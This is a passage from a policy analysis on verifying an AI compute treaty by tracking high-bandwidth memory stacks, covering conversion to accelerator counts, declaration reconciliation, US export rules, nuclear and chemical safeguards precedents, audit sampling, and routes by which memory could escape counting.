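The H100 (SXM version) and H200 have the same peak computing power. Their values in the table differ slightly because Nvidia's 2022 figures were preliminary and rounded. The H200 has more and faster memory, and uses six stacks rather than the five Nvidia counts for the H100. Six million stacks would therefore make 1.2 million H100s or 1 million H200s, and the H100s would have 20 percent more total peak computing power.

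Chips with the same number of memory stacks can also differ in computing power. The B200 and B300 both have eight stacks, but the B300 can do 50 percent more 4-bit calculations per second than the earlier Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Blackwell Ultra GB300 Amped With 288GB Of HBM3e*. The two versions of the H100 have the same number of stacks and the same amount of memory, but the PCIe version has 20 percent less computing power.

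A treaty body would therefore have to convert stacks into numbers of each accelerator model, then add up the models' computing power, rather than multiply stacks by an average amount of computing power. It would also need to update the conversion regularly, because designers keep adding memory. Patel and colleagues describe a planned Nvidia model, Rubin Ultra, with 1,024 gigabytes of HBM, almost 13 times as much as the H100.

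### Product mix

The type of memory sometimes shows which accelerator model it is for. An accelerator built for eight-die stacks cannot take 12-die ones, so a shipment list that gave the number of dies per stack would separate memory for the B300 from memory for the B200. But the H200 and B200 use the same eight-die HBM3E, and Nvidia can switch stacks between them without asking the memory makers to change anything.

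Suppose Nvidia has 6 million of these stacks and loses none. This table shows three ways it could use them. A B200 counts as 2.27 H100s because it has 2.27 times the 8-bit computing power.

| Use of the 6 million stacks | Accelerators | Computing power, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All in H200s | 1,000,000 | 1.00 million |
| Half in H200s, half in B200s | 875,000 | 1.35 million |
| All in B200s | 750,000 | 1.71 million |

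The memory used in a batch of H200s would make a quarter fewer B200s, but those B200s would have about 70 percent more computing power in total. IFP uses the same arithmetic to estimate what the United States gives up when Nvidia makes H200s for China. If HBM3E is the limiting factor, every 100,000 H200s use memory that could have gone into 75,000 B200s.

The mix can also change quickly. IFP describes reports that Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s in early 2026, stopped in early March while it waited for Chinese approval to import them, and moved the capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. Later that month, Nvidia said it was restarting H200 production. A production plan filed in January would have been out of date by March, so designers would have to declare their actual output.

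For each model, a designer should declare every month:

- how many accelerators it finished, how many failed and how many were still in production
- the number of stacks physically fitted to each, with the memory makers' part numbers
- its peak computing power in the treaty's chosen number format
- any change to the design that affects these figures.

The treaty body could then check the declaration against memory deliveries. If Nvidia declared 500,000 H200s and 375,000 B200s, the H200s should have used 3 million stacks and the B200s another 3 million, for a total of 6 million. If the memory makers had delivered 7 million and neither stock nor losses explained the difference, the treaty body would have a discrepancy of 1 million stacks to investigate.

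A designer could defeat this check, however, by misreporting how many of each model it made. Four H200s use as many memory stacks as three B200s, so the same company could hide 60,000 B200s by declaring 80,000 H200s that it never made. It would report 580,000 H200s and 315,000 B200s, which also need exactly 6 million stacks. The memory records would balance, although the hidden B200s had the computing power of about 136,000 H100s. To catch the lie, the treaty body would need records that distinguish the two models, such as the number of processor dies of each kind, or it would have to notice that nobody owned the extra H200s.

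Outsiders already struggle with a simpler version of this problem. Nvidia reports its H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has 76 percent more memory. To estimate the split, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to six pieces of public evidence, including press reports and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive. The evidence suggests that H200s made up about 5 percent of combined shipments in the second quarter of 2024, 55 percent in the fourth quarter and 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025. A treaty body with Nvidia's production records would not have to estimate these shares. The memory makers' lists would also help, because most H100s use HBM3 and the H200 uses HBM3E, but other Nvidia models use those types too.

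### The delay between delivery and finished accelerator

A stack delivered in March may not be part of a finished accelerator until May or later. Epoch AI assumes that memory goes into a package about eight weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, with a range of eight to 16 weeks. So while production is growing, dividing a quarter's deliveries by the number of stacks per accelerator overestimates how many accelerators were finished that quarter.

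Suppose a site receives 6 million stacks from October to December, 8 million from January to March and 10 million from April to June, at a steady rate within each quarter. Each accelerator has eight stacks and nothing is lost. Dividing the last quarter's deliveries by eight gives an estimate of 1.25 million accelerators finished between April and June. But if each stack takes eight weeks to become part of a finished accelerator, the true number is about 1.10 million, and if it takes 16 weeks, the number is about 940,000.

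The treaty body would not have to guess the delay if the stock figures included stacks in unfinished packages. With a delay of eight weeks, the site in this example would have about 1.2 million more stacks in stock at the end of June than at the end of March. Subtracting those from the 10 million received leaves 8.8 million, enough for 1.10 million accelerators at eight stacks each. The site's stock records would have to be accurate on the last day of each reporting period.

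Without stock records, a small change in timing can move a large amount of memory from one period to another. In an analysis of supply constraints, Epoch AI started from a global HBM market of $35 billion in 2025. When it shifted the period back eight weeks to match the accelerators sold that year, the figure fell 10 percent, to about $31.6 billion.

### Epoch AI's estimates of memory use

Epoch AI has already done a similar calculation in the other direction. It first estimates how many accelerators Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon made, then works out how much memory they must have used:

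> HBM used, in dollars = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Dividing by the packaging yield adds the memory lost in failed packages. The result is in dollars because the best public estimates of the HBM market's size are in dollars. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To estimate the market in a single quarter, Epoch AI divides one maker's HBM revenue by its market share, using Counterpoint Research's figures. For example, the estimate would be $8 billion for a maker with $4 billion of HBM revenue and half the market. If the maker's real share were 45 percent, the market would be $8.9 billion.

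The number of accelerators is also an estimate, because companies report revenue for whole divisions rather than individual models. To match a count based on memory deliveries, Epoch AI has to add accelerators that designers made but did not sell, which sales figures omit. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which would contain 4.2 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier write-down covered another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a model that Nvidia could no longer export to China after US restrictions in April 2025.

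Epoch AI runs its model 10,000 times, drawing each input from a plausible range, and reports the median and a 90 percent interval, according to its *FAQ*. Some intervals are wide. Epoch AI estimated that Google shipped 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with an interval from 261,000 to 628,000. It had to project that quarter from revenue guidance by Broadcom, Google's chip partner. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual totals than in its quarterly figures, which depend heavily on assumptions about timing and inventory.

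By these estimates, the four designers used about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from 66 percent in 2024. Nvidia's use almost tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. Epoch AI compares its shares for 2025 with those of the market research firm TrendForce:

| Designer | Share of HBM by value, Epoch AI | Share of HBM by value, TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
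| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| Total | 90% | 95% |

The totals agree closely enough for studying the market, but not for verifying a treaty. They differ by 5 percentage points, or $1.75 billion in a $35 billion market. At an illustrative price of $400 per stack, that would buy about 4.4 million stacks, enough for almost 550,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

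A treaty body would most want to understand the remaining 10 percent in Epoch AI's estimate. It may include memory bought by other designers, stock that Epoch AI did not count, and errors in the model. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, there is about a 5 percent chance that its estimate for the four designers exceeds the entire supply, so there may be no remainder. In the last quarter of 2024, the remainder was more than a third of the market, which Epoch AI attributes partly to large shipments to China that December.

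### What company records would settle

Many of Epoch AI's assumptions concern facts that the companies already know. This table lists the main assumptions and the records that could replace them.

| Unknown | Epoch AI's assumption | Record that would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Total HBM supplied | $35 billion in 2025, divided into quarters using market shares | Memory makers' shipment lists, in stacks |
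| HBM in Nvidia's stock of materials for GPUs | 30–70% of its value | Stock counts at Nvidia and its packaging sites |
| Nvidia's unfinished chips that already contain HBM | 55–82% | Packaging sites' production records |
| Share of AMD's stock related to AI accelerators | 15–70% | AMD's stock records for each product |
| HBM held for Google and Amazon | Not modelled | Stock records of both companies and their partners |
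| Packaging losses | 1–5% for the mature process | Packaging sites' test and scrap records |
| Number of each model made | Estimated mainly from revenue | Designers' production records |

The records would also be more recent than the estimates, which in late November 2026 still ended with the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Monthly declarations would be only weeks behind.

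US export officials already face some of the same gaps in information. Under a rule from January 2026, a company that wants to sell H200s to China must certify that the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States. IFP concludes that public information cannot show whether this is true for chips already in stock. It suggests that officials ask the seller how many chips it has, how many are in production and when it will deliver them, and ask the HBM suppliers whether their capacity for the relevant type of memory is fully committed. These questions are about whether one sale would displace another, but several of the answers could also be used in the formula.

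The memory makers could supply only the first record in the table. Their part numbers would help identify some models, but stock, losses and production figures would have to come from the designers and their packaging companies. A treaty that required only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron to report would give a good figure for stacks delivered, but the other terms of the formula would still depend on estimates like Epoch AI's.

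## Checking the declarations against other records

A memory maker and an accelerator designer could file declarations that agree with each other and are both false. Before trusting either declaration, the treaty body would have to compare it with other companies' and governments' records. A computer could make most of these comparisons each month, and auditors would visit only to check original documents and count stock.

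### One month at one packaging site

Nobody has published a procedure for checking HBM declarations against other records, so the steps here adapt the way companies routinely reconcile their books with those of their suppliers.

The treaty body would start by matching the memory makers' shipments with the packaging site's receipts. Suppose the makers' lists for March show 4 million stacks going to a site in Taiwan, but the site recorded only 3.96 million arriving. The treaty body should compare the lists line by line, using waybill numbers, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. It might explain the missing 40,000 stacks like this:

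| Explanation | Stacks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three batches were still in transit on 31 March | 28,800 | The site's receipts for early April |
| The carrier took one batch to the designer's warehouse | 9,600 | Delivery receipt and a count at the warehouse |
| The site refused some damaged stacks on arrival | 1,600 | Return waybill and the maker's record of returns |

Each explanation creates something else to check. For example, the three late batches should appear in April's receipts, and the warehouse should now report its stock.

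Next, the treaty body would use the material balance to compare the site's receipts with the designer's finished accelerators. If the site started March with 1 million stacks, received 3.96 million, lost 60,000 in packaging and ended with 1.1 million, it put 3.8 million into finished accelerators, or 475,000 accelerators at eight stacks each. If the designer declared 474,000, the treaty body would ask about the other 1,000. The designer might still be testing 700 that the site had already counted as finished, which would leave 300 accelerators, or 2,400 stacks, unexplained. A site that works for several designers would need a separate balance for each designer and each type of memory, because otherwise a surplus in one could hide a shortage in another.

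Customs data would provide a check from outside the industry. When a batch flies from Korea to Taiwan, both customs offices should have an entry with a date, a quantity and the name of the recipient. National trade totals would be much less useful, because the international customs code for memory chips, 8542.32, covers every kind of memory. Some deliveries may not appear in customs data, because Micron makes some of its HBM in Taiwan and can supply a packaging site there without exporting it.

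Auditors would then count the physical stock. They should count every warehouse and packaging site on the same day, or a company could move the same pallets from one building to another and have them counted twice. Monthly counts would be impractical, but one or two surprise counts a year might be enough if the auditors used the shipping papers to work back from the day of the count to the last month-end. They should also open some packages and test a few stacks, since a box of rejects could look like a box of good ones.

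Most mismatches will probably come from late deliveries, wrong site codes and returns, so the treaty body should first give the companies a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to explain them. If they cannot, it should ask the carrier or the bank for documents and then send someone to the site. A company that finds a mistake should file a correction and leave the original declaration on record.

When the treaty body closes the balance for March, it should carry the 2,400 unexplained stacks forward in a running total. Honest mistakes should cause both shortages and surpluses, so a shortage one month is often followed by a surplus. A shortage of 2,400 every month would add up to 28,800 stacks a year, enough for 3,600 accelerators, or 225 clusters of 16.

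### License Exception HBM

The United States already requires some companies to compare the number of HBM stacks they send to a packaging site with the number that come back. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, introduced this rule in December 2024 together with new limits on HBM exports. Companies now need a licence to send most HBM to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, or to companies with headquarters there. The limits apply to memory with a bandwidth density (the speed at which it can move data, divided by its area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

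The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets out when a company can ship this memory without a licence. It covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM4 stack that moves 2,000 gigabytes a second would need an area of about 600 square millimetres to qualify, several times its real size. The exception is a precedent for the method, but because of this limit it does not produce a count of the memory a treaty body would care about most.

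The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a list of partner countries, which includes South Korea, and cannot have a Chinese parent company. If the memory is going to China, the designer of the finished chip must buy it directly. The exporter must send it straight to the packaging site. It cannot sell to distributors, and it can use an intermediary only if the packaging site has hired one for freight or customs clearance. It also cannot send the memory for packaging at a Chinese facility that makes advanced chips. What happens after packaging depends on who owns the site:

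| | Site with US or partner-country headquarters and no Chinese parent | Any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Where the finished chips go | To the designer | Back to the exporter, then to the buyer |
| Who confirms | The packaging site, in writing, to the memory producer | The exporter |
| What they confirm | The site packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer | The finished chips contain as many stacks as the exporter sent |
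| What a gap above 1 percent triggers | No specific rule | A halt to trade until the exporter resolves it |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the chips to go back to the exporter so that the exporter can confirm that nobody diverted them, and it treats the sites in the first column as lower risk (*New BIS License Type C71*, 2024). Those sites include Taiwanese packaging companies. If a treaty copied this rule, TSMC could send a written confirmation without reporting how many stacks it had used.

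In the second column, a gap above 1 percent raises what BIS calls a red flag. The exporter cannot pass the finished chips to the designer, or send more HBM to that designer or packaging site, until it resolves the problem. If it is unable to resolve it, it must report to BIS within 60 days of discovering the gap. The report includes the date of shipment, the quantities sent and returned, the names of the companies, the end use, and the exporter's efforts to explain the gap.

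Ordinary packaging losses could often set off this alarm. If a site receives 10,000 stacks and ruins 2 percent of them, the finished chips will contain 9,800, and the exporter will have to account for the other 200. A treaty could avoid this by having the site declare its scrap and keep it for inspection, then applying the limit only to stacks that were still unaccounted for. The 1 percent limit would also be too loose for a treaty. In the March example, 1 percent of the site's receipts is 39,600 stacks, enough for 4,950 accelerators in a single month.

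#### Whether the rule still stands, and who uses it

The rule was apparently still in force in August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2025 version of the regulations shows no amendments to it. The following month, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on chip exports to China by amending other parts of the regulations. Lexaris' August copy of *15 CFR Part 740* still lists the exception in its contents. A related general licence, which in some cases allows packaging of chips that would otherwise be too powerful for the exception, expires on 31 December 2026.

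There appear to be no public figures on how many companies use the exception or how many gaps they have found. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) forecast only about 10 notifications a year. This is an estimate of paperwork, so it is weak evidence that the method works.

Two smaller parts of the system would be useful to copy. Exporters must identify controlled HBM on the commercial invoice, and anyone who uses the exception for a shipment from the United States must enter the code C71 in the electronic export filing. The code lets officials find these shipments among other memory exports. But a shipment from Korea to China would not ordinarily need a US export filing, so treaty members would have to agree on a code for all their customs offices to use.

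#### When a packaging company can vouch for a count

In January 2025 BIS issued another rule, which tightened checks on chip factories and packaging companies and created lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. In some cases, a factory must get a statement about the finished chip from an approved packaging company before it can ship the unfinished one. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's US trade association, objected in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025). It argued that a packaging company cannot vouch for a chip it has not yet received, and that only the company doing the packaging can verify the number of transistors.

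The association represents companies that would like lighter rules, but this objection makes practical sense and should apply equally to memory. Before packaging, the site can confirm only how many stacks it plans to use, so the treaty body should wait for the number actually used. The association also asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which make manufacturing more even but do no calculations. A treaty would need a similar rule for dummy or disabled stacks, such as the sixth position on the H100.

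### What nuclear and chemical inspectors do about gaps

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has compared records like these for decades. If a plant ships 100 kilograms of nuclear material and the recipient measures 99.8, the 0.2-kilogram gap is called a shipper-receiver difference. The plant also draws up a material balance at the end of each period, and any unexplained difference is called material unaccounted for.

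How often gaps arise depends on what the plant handles. An ordinary power reactor receives fuel in numbered assemblies, so its material unaccounted for should be zero, and anything else needs investigation. Plants that process powders and liquids almost always have a gap, because no two measurements agree exactly. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 1 percent is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

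A site can count HBM stacks exactly, even if it breaks some. In this respect they are more like nuclear fuel assemblies than plutonium solution, which has to be measured. Once the site has accounted for its scrap, a treaty body could reasonably expect the gap between the site's records and its physical count to be close to zero. Any remaining gap would suggest a mistake or a missing stack rather than measurement error.

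Large discrepancies in nuclear material accounts have taken a long time to resolve. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over 25 years, about 3 percent of the total. Officials attributed most of the difference to radioactive decay and plutonium in the waste, and a later revision left 59 kilograms unexplained. In 2005, a growing discrepancy in the accounts at Britain's THORP plant helped operators find a broken pipe, which had leaked about 83 cubic metres of radioactive liquid inside the building over several months. A similar delay in detecting diverted HBM could give the diverter enough time to build accelerators with it.

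The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging comparison. Each member declares its yearly imports and exports of certain industrial chemicals, broken down by country, and the treaty's secretariat checks the importing countries' figures against the exporting countries'. Mismatches have been a persistent problem, often for innocent reasons. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, or one country may count goods in transit while the other does not. Some importers may not know that they have to report.

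The secretariat asks both governments to clarify, but usually only when the difference exceeds the declaration threshold for that chemical, which is 30 tonnes for the most widely traded group. In 2008 the members adopted guidelines that define imports and exports as physical movements between countries and exclude transit. A compute treaty should settle such definitions before the first declarations arrive. Comparing records would also be easier under a compute treaty, because a few companies would supply monthly records of individual shipments, while the chemical secretariat has to compare national totals for a whole year.

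### How many records to check

The treaty body could match every shipment by computer, but a match would show only that the declarations agreed with each other. To find out whether they were true, auditors would have to check a random sample against the original documents.

If 1 percent of the records are false, a record picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being accurate. The chance that 300 randomly chosen records are all accurate is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so auditors who check 300 have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1 percent are false, that chance falls to about 26 percent. The auditors would then need to check about 3,000 records to have a 95 percent chance, or fewer if the whole set of records was small.

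These percentages are less reassuring when converted into accelerators. An industry that builds 10 million accelerators a year with eight stacks each would need about 8,300 shipments of 9,600 stacks each. If 1 percent of the shipments were false, those would contain about 800,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 accelerators. A cheat who needed one false shipment, enough for 1,200 accelerators, would have a 96 percent chance of escaping a random sample of 300. Auditors should check every first delivery to a new buyer or address and sample the rest at random. The treaty body should choose the sample after the companies have filed, so that they cannot prepare only the records they expect it to check.

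The calculation also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, the chance of finding at least one false record in 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 percent, and the auditors need about 600 checks to get back to 95 percent. Comparing a maker's declaration with the maker's own invoice might almost always miss a lie, since the same person could have written both. The auditors should get waybills directly from the carrier or payment records directly from the bank.

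Auditors can't find a shipment that the maker left off its list by sampling that list. They would have to start with physical objects, such as stacks on a packaging site's shelves or accelerators in a declared data centre, and trace their lot or serial numbers back to the list. They should also sample the factory's test records and check where the stacks that passed were sent. None of these checks would detect a secret packaging site that received stacks from a secret production run.

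### Who should do the checking

National export-control authorities already do some of this work. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It made 1,786 of them after shipment, to see what had happened to the goods. Checking a sample of 300 HBM shipments a year would be a substantial but not unreasonable addition to that workload. A national authority can also pursue a case much further than an auditor can. For example, BIS helped lead the investigation behind a March 2026 indictment that accuses three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

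One weakness of these checks is that a government may not want to catch its own companies. SK hynix and Samsung are very important to South Korea's economy, as Nvidia is to America's. The government itself might also be cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the most serious violators would be well-resourced states. Such a state could make its customs records match a false declaration. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. These would be particularly useful here because an employee may know about a shipment that is missing from all the records.

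Accounting firms know how to test stock records and already see the memory makers' books. US export rules also use private companies to check facts on which an export depends. Companies that send medical devices to Russia under one licence exception may use an internationally accredited auditing firm for spot-checks on distribution. The January 2026 policy on chip exports to China requires third-party testing in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Neither rule involves counting memory for an international body.

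A treaty body could not rely on the accounting firms' existing audits alone. Those audits look for errors large enough to matter to investors, so they could miss an error equal to the memory in thousands of accelerators. One percent of the $8.57 billion of inventory that Micron held in May 2026 is about $86 million, which at an illustrative $400 per stack would buy enough memory for almost 27,000 accelerators. Each firm also works for the company it audits and may not want to lose the business. For this work, the treaty body should choose the firm, pay it and set the margin of error in stacks.

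Treaty inspectors would be the most independent, and they could compare records from companies in different countries without requiring one government to trust another's conclusions. But they would need training in how memory makers keep their books, and the companies might object more to admitting foreign officials than to admitting another accountant.

The best arrangement is probably to divide the work between accounting firms and treaty inspectors. The firms would do the routine document checks, while the inspectors would choose the samples, attend the stock counts and investigate any gaps the firms could not explain. National authorities would help them get access, as far as domestic law allowed. Nuclear safeguards already work partly this way, with each state running its own accounting system and the IAEA checking the results independently.

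The work might need to be divided differently in Taiwan, because China could object to any arrangement that treated the government there as a party to the treaty. An accounting firm could do more of the work at Taiwanese packaging sites under a private contract, and inspectors could visit under a three-way agreement like the one that already gives the IAEA access.

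## Where memory could go uncounted and what would reveal it

Comparing declarations works only for memory that somebody has declared. Stacks could go uncounted because a company bought them before the treaty began, resold them, wrote them off as scrap, sold them to a false customer or never recorded making them. Most of these gaps would leave signs, though often in the records of a company other than the memory maker.

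### Stock bought before a treaty

When the US government announced its limits on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024, it gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that December. That would be enough for 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, if every stack was usable and went into an accelerator.

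Freed and colleagues report that the limits had been expected for nine months and that Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled another 6 million Samsung stacks, for a total of 13 million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same total but attributes 11.4 million stacks to Samsung and the rest to other suppliers and routes. The difference of 1.6 million Samsung stacks is enough for 200,000 accelerators. The agreement on the total is weak support for it, because the later estimates may well draw on SemiAnalysis' work. Samsung's shipping papers for 2024 would settle how much it sent.

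Estimating how much of the stockpile is left takes more guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei, then subtracts the memory in the Ascend accelerators that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. It also assumes that one in five packages failed. In stacks, the calculation looks like this:

| Item | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, at 80 percent | 10.4 |
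| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, at four each | 1.2 |
| Used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, at eight each | 4.9 |
| Lost in packaging | 1.5 |
| Left with Huawei at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

After further packaging losses, the remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The estimate falls to 150,000 if Huawei received 70 percent of the stockpile and rises to 410,000 if it received 90 percent. It excludes the 2.6 million stacks assigned to other Chinese companies in the calculation. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects the stockpile to last into 2026.

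After a treaty began, the main sign that a designer was using old stock would be that it finished more accelerators than its declared memory deliveries could supply. The type of memory could be another sign. Epoch AI reports that the Samsung stockpile was largely eight-layer HBM2E, which does not suit Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT. An inspector who found HBM2E in a newly made accelerator would have good reason to ask when the designer bought it. Memory type would be a weaker sign if the stockpile were of the current generation.

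Treaty negotiations would probably give buyers even more warning than the US export rules did. The makers' declaration for past years should show what buyers bought, but buyers should also have to declare any stacks they had not yet used. Koopmanschap and Barten treat hidden stock mainly as a problem at the start of a treaty, because their scheme would track every new chip afterwards. Unused stacks weaken that assumption, because their owner could turn them into accelerators years later if it also had processors and somewhere to package them. Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, by SemiAnalysis' count.

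### Resale through intermediaries

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) reported that Samsung HBM was still reaching China after the ban. It alleged that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's distributor in Greater China, had supplied the memory to Faraday, a chip design company, which exported it inside products with processors weak enough to be legal. Buyers in China then allegedly recovered the memory. The paper's evidence was a steep rise in CoAsia's revenue just after the controls began. That fits the allegation, but revenue alone cannot establish what a company sold or who finally received it.

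In an August 2025 article, SemiAnalysis described the trade as continuing. A month later it believed the trade had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. But the fall in revenue could equally mean that the memory was now moving through someone else.

Epoch AI has used the revenue figures to estimate how much memory was smuggled. It treats the companies' revenue above its usual level as sales of smuggled memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of that memory. By this method, memory smuggled in 2026 would supply about 80,000 Ascend 950DTs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and advises readers to treat it as a scenario. At four stacks each, those accelerators would contain 320,000 stacks. An industry that built 10 million eight-stack accelerators a year would use 80 million stacks, so the smuggled memory would equal 0.4 percent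 of its use. A material balance for the whole world could easily miss an amount that small, but a separate balance for each buyer would be much more likely to catch it.

On 2 November 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that smugglers were using a similar method to move Samsung and SK hynix memory out of South Korea, according to SBS's *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* attributes much of the account to a smuggler and a broker it does not name. South Korean customs had found about $560 million of trade violations by May 2026, roughly a third of them in strategic goods, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026). The customs findings make the report more believable, but the total covers many products and does not show how much HBM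 was involved.

SK hynix replied that it complies with US and Korean export law and has not supplied Huawei since the 2020 restrictions. Samsung has also said it stopped doing business with Huawei, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. There is no evidence that either company sold directly to Huawei. Both statements could still be true if one of their customers resold the memory.

The most useful sign of resale is a buyer ordering more memory than its own products need. In an earlier Korean case, a company ordered more restricted signal-converter chips from official distributors than it needed and smuggled the surplus to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China* reports that the smuggling went on for three years and that customs discovered it only months after it ended. The company was also buying for a legitimate business,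 so its orders did not look suspicious. Monthly figures for its purchases, output and stock might have exposed the surplus much sooner.

Distributors and small design companies should therefore file the same shipment lists and stock statements as the memory makers, unless the treaty bans sales to distributors, as License Exception HBM does. The treaty should also count the stacks in all products, even those with weak processors. A design that pairs a lot of expensive memory with a cheap processor makes little commercial sense, so it should stand out in the memory maker's qualification file.

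Black-market prices are harder to interpret. The broker told The Information that an HBM3E stack sold for several hundred dollars in China a year ago and now costs about $4,000. At Epoch AI's assumed $15 per gigabyte, a 24-gigabyte stack would cost $360. A large gap between the legal and illegal price gives people a strong reason to smuggle, but it is weak evidence of how much memory they move. A large supply of smuggled memory would probably lower the price.

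Some of the memory on the Chinese market comes from old Nvidia accelerators or from manufacturers that cancelled their projects. The treaty body might already have counted the stacks in an old accelerator as used and then subtracted the accelerator as scrap, so owners who scrap an accelerator should have to record what happened to its memory. A manufacturer that cancels a project should keep declaring its unused stacks until it sells, uses or destroys them.

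### Overstated scrap and losses

A packaging site could report good accelerators as failures and sell them, or overstate how many stacks it damaged and keep the difference. Real losses may be high enough to make such claims believable. Patterson (2026) reports in *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say* that Counterpoint Research's co-founder sees yield risk and high scrap costs in TSMC's method of packaging HBM. Losses tend to rise when a site starts making a new product, so a fixed limit on reported losses would flag honest sites during a difficult launch and leave dishonest ones room to cheat later, when real losses are lower.

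The treaty body could compare each site's losses with its own earlier results and with those of other sites that package the same accelerator. It could also compare lost memory with lost processors. Each Nvidia Blackwell accelerator joins two large processor dies and eight stacks, so a site that reports 10,000 failed packages should have lost 20,000 dies and 80,000 stacks. If its records show only 12,000 dies lost, enough for 6,000 packages, the treaty body should ask what happened to the memory from the other 4,000.

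That comparison would fail if the site reported whole accelerators as scrap, because the numbers of dies and stacks would still match. If the designer was not involved in the false reporting, it might object to paying for so many failures. If the designer was involved, the best evidence would be the scrap. Inspectors should check a sample of the failed packages that the site has kept, then watch the packages being destroyed so that the site cannot present the same scrap twice.

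Memory makers could also overstate how many stacks fail in production and keep the undeclared working stacks off their shipment lists. The number of layers in a stack provides a rough check on the reported failure rate. In a simplified calculation, Patel and colleagues find that a little under 90 percent of 12-layer stacks should work if each layer succeeds 99 percent of the time. Suppose a factory attempts 3 million 12-layer stacks and reports that 80 percent work. If 89 percent actually work, the factory has 270,000 undeclared stacks, enough for 33,750 accelerators with eight stacks each.

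The 80 percent figure could still be accurate, because small defects that are harmless in a short stack can add up in a taller one. But it would justify a visit to the factory, where auditors could read the test machines' original logs and retest some of the rejects.

### False end users

A company that cannot legally buy memory might use another company to order it. The best-documented case involves processors. The US House Select Committee on China describes Sophgo as a front company through which Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. TSMC has since cut ties with Sophgo and reported the transactions to US authorities. It says it has not supplied Huawei directly since September 2020. The US began investigating TSMC after one of its chips was found in a Huawei product, so TSMC's customer checks had evidently not been enough.

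Sellers of chipmaking equipment have faced the same problem. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, that several Chinese companies had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American exporters (*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*).

A false buyer might have a convincing order and a real bank account but would find it harder to show what became of the memory. A genuine designer should be able to show either accelerators leaving a packaging site and the customers who bought them, or a growing stock of memory that an auditor can count. The treaty body could check the buyer's output against the packaging site's records, compare the processor in the qualification file with known designs, and look up the buyer's owners and directors in company registers. A payment from an unrelated company would also be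 a reason to ask questions.

These checks should begin when a maker gives notice of its first shipment to a new buyer, because a false buyer could receive millions of parts before its lack of products became obvious. The memory makers may soon have better customer records. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for South Korean chipmakers* reported in November 2026 that tighter US scrutiny of Nvidia's exports could force Samsung and SK hynix to verify more about end users, intended uses and re-exports. Washington had not announced any new rules.

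### Unrecorded production

A memory maker could leave some of its production out of its records, but it would still have used silicon wafers. If each wafer gives 500 usable DRAM dies, a thousand undeclared wafers would make about 41,700 stacks of 12 layers each before stacking losses, enough for about 5,200 accelerators with eight stacks each.

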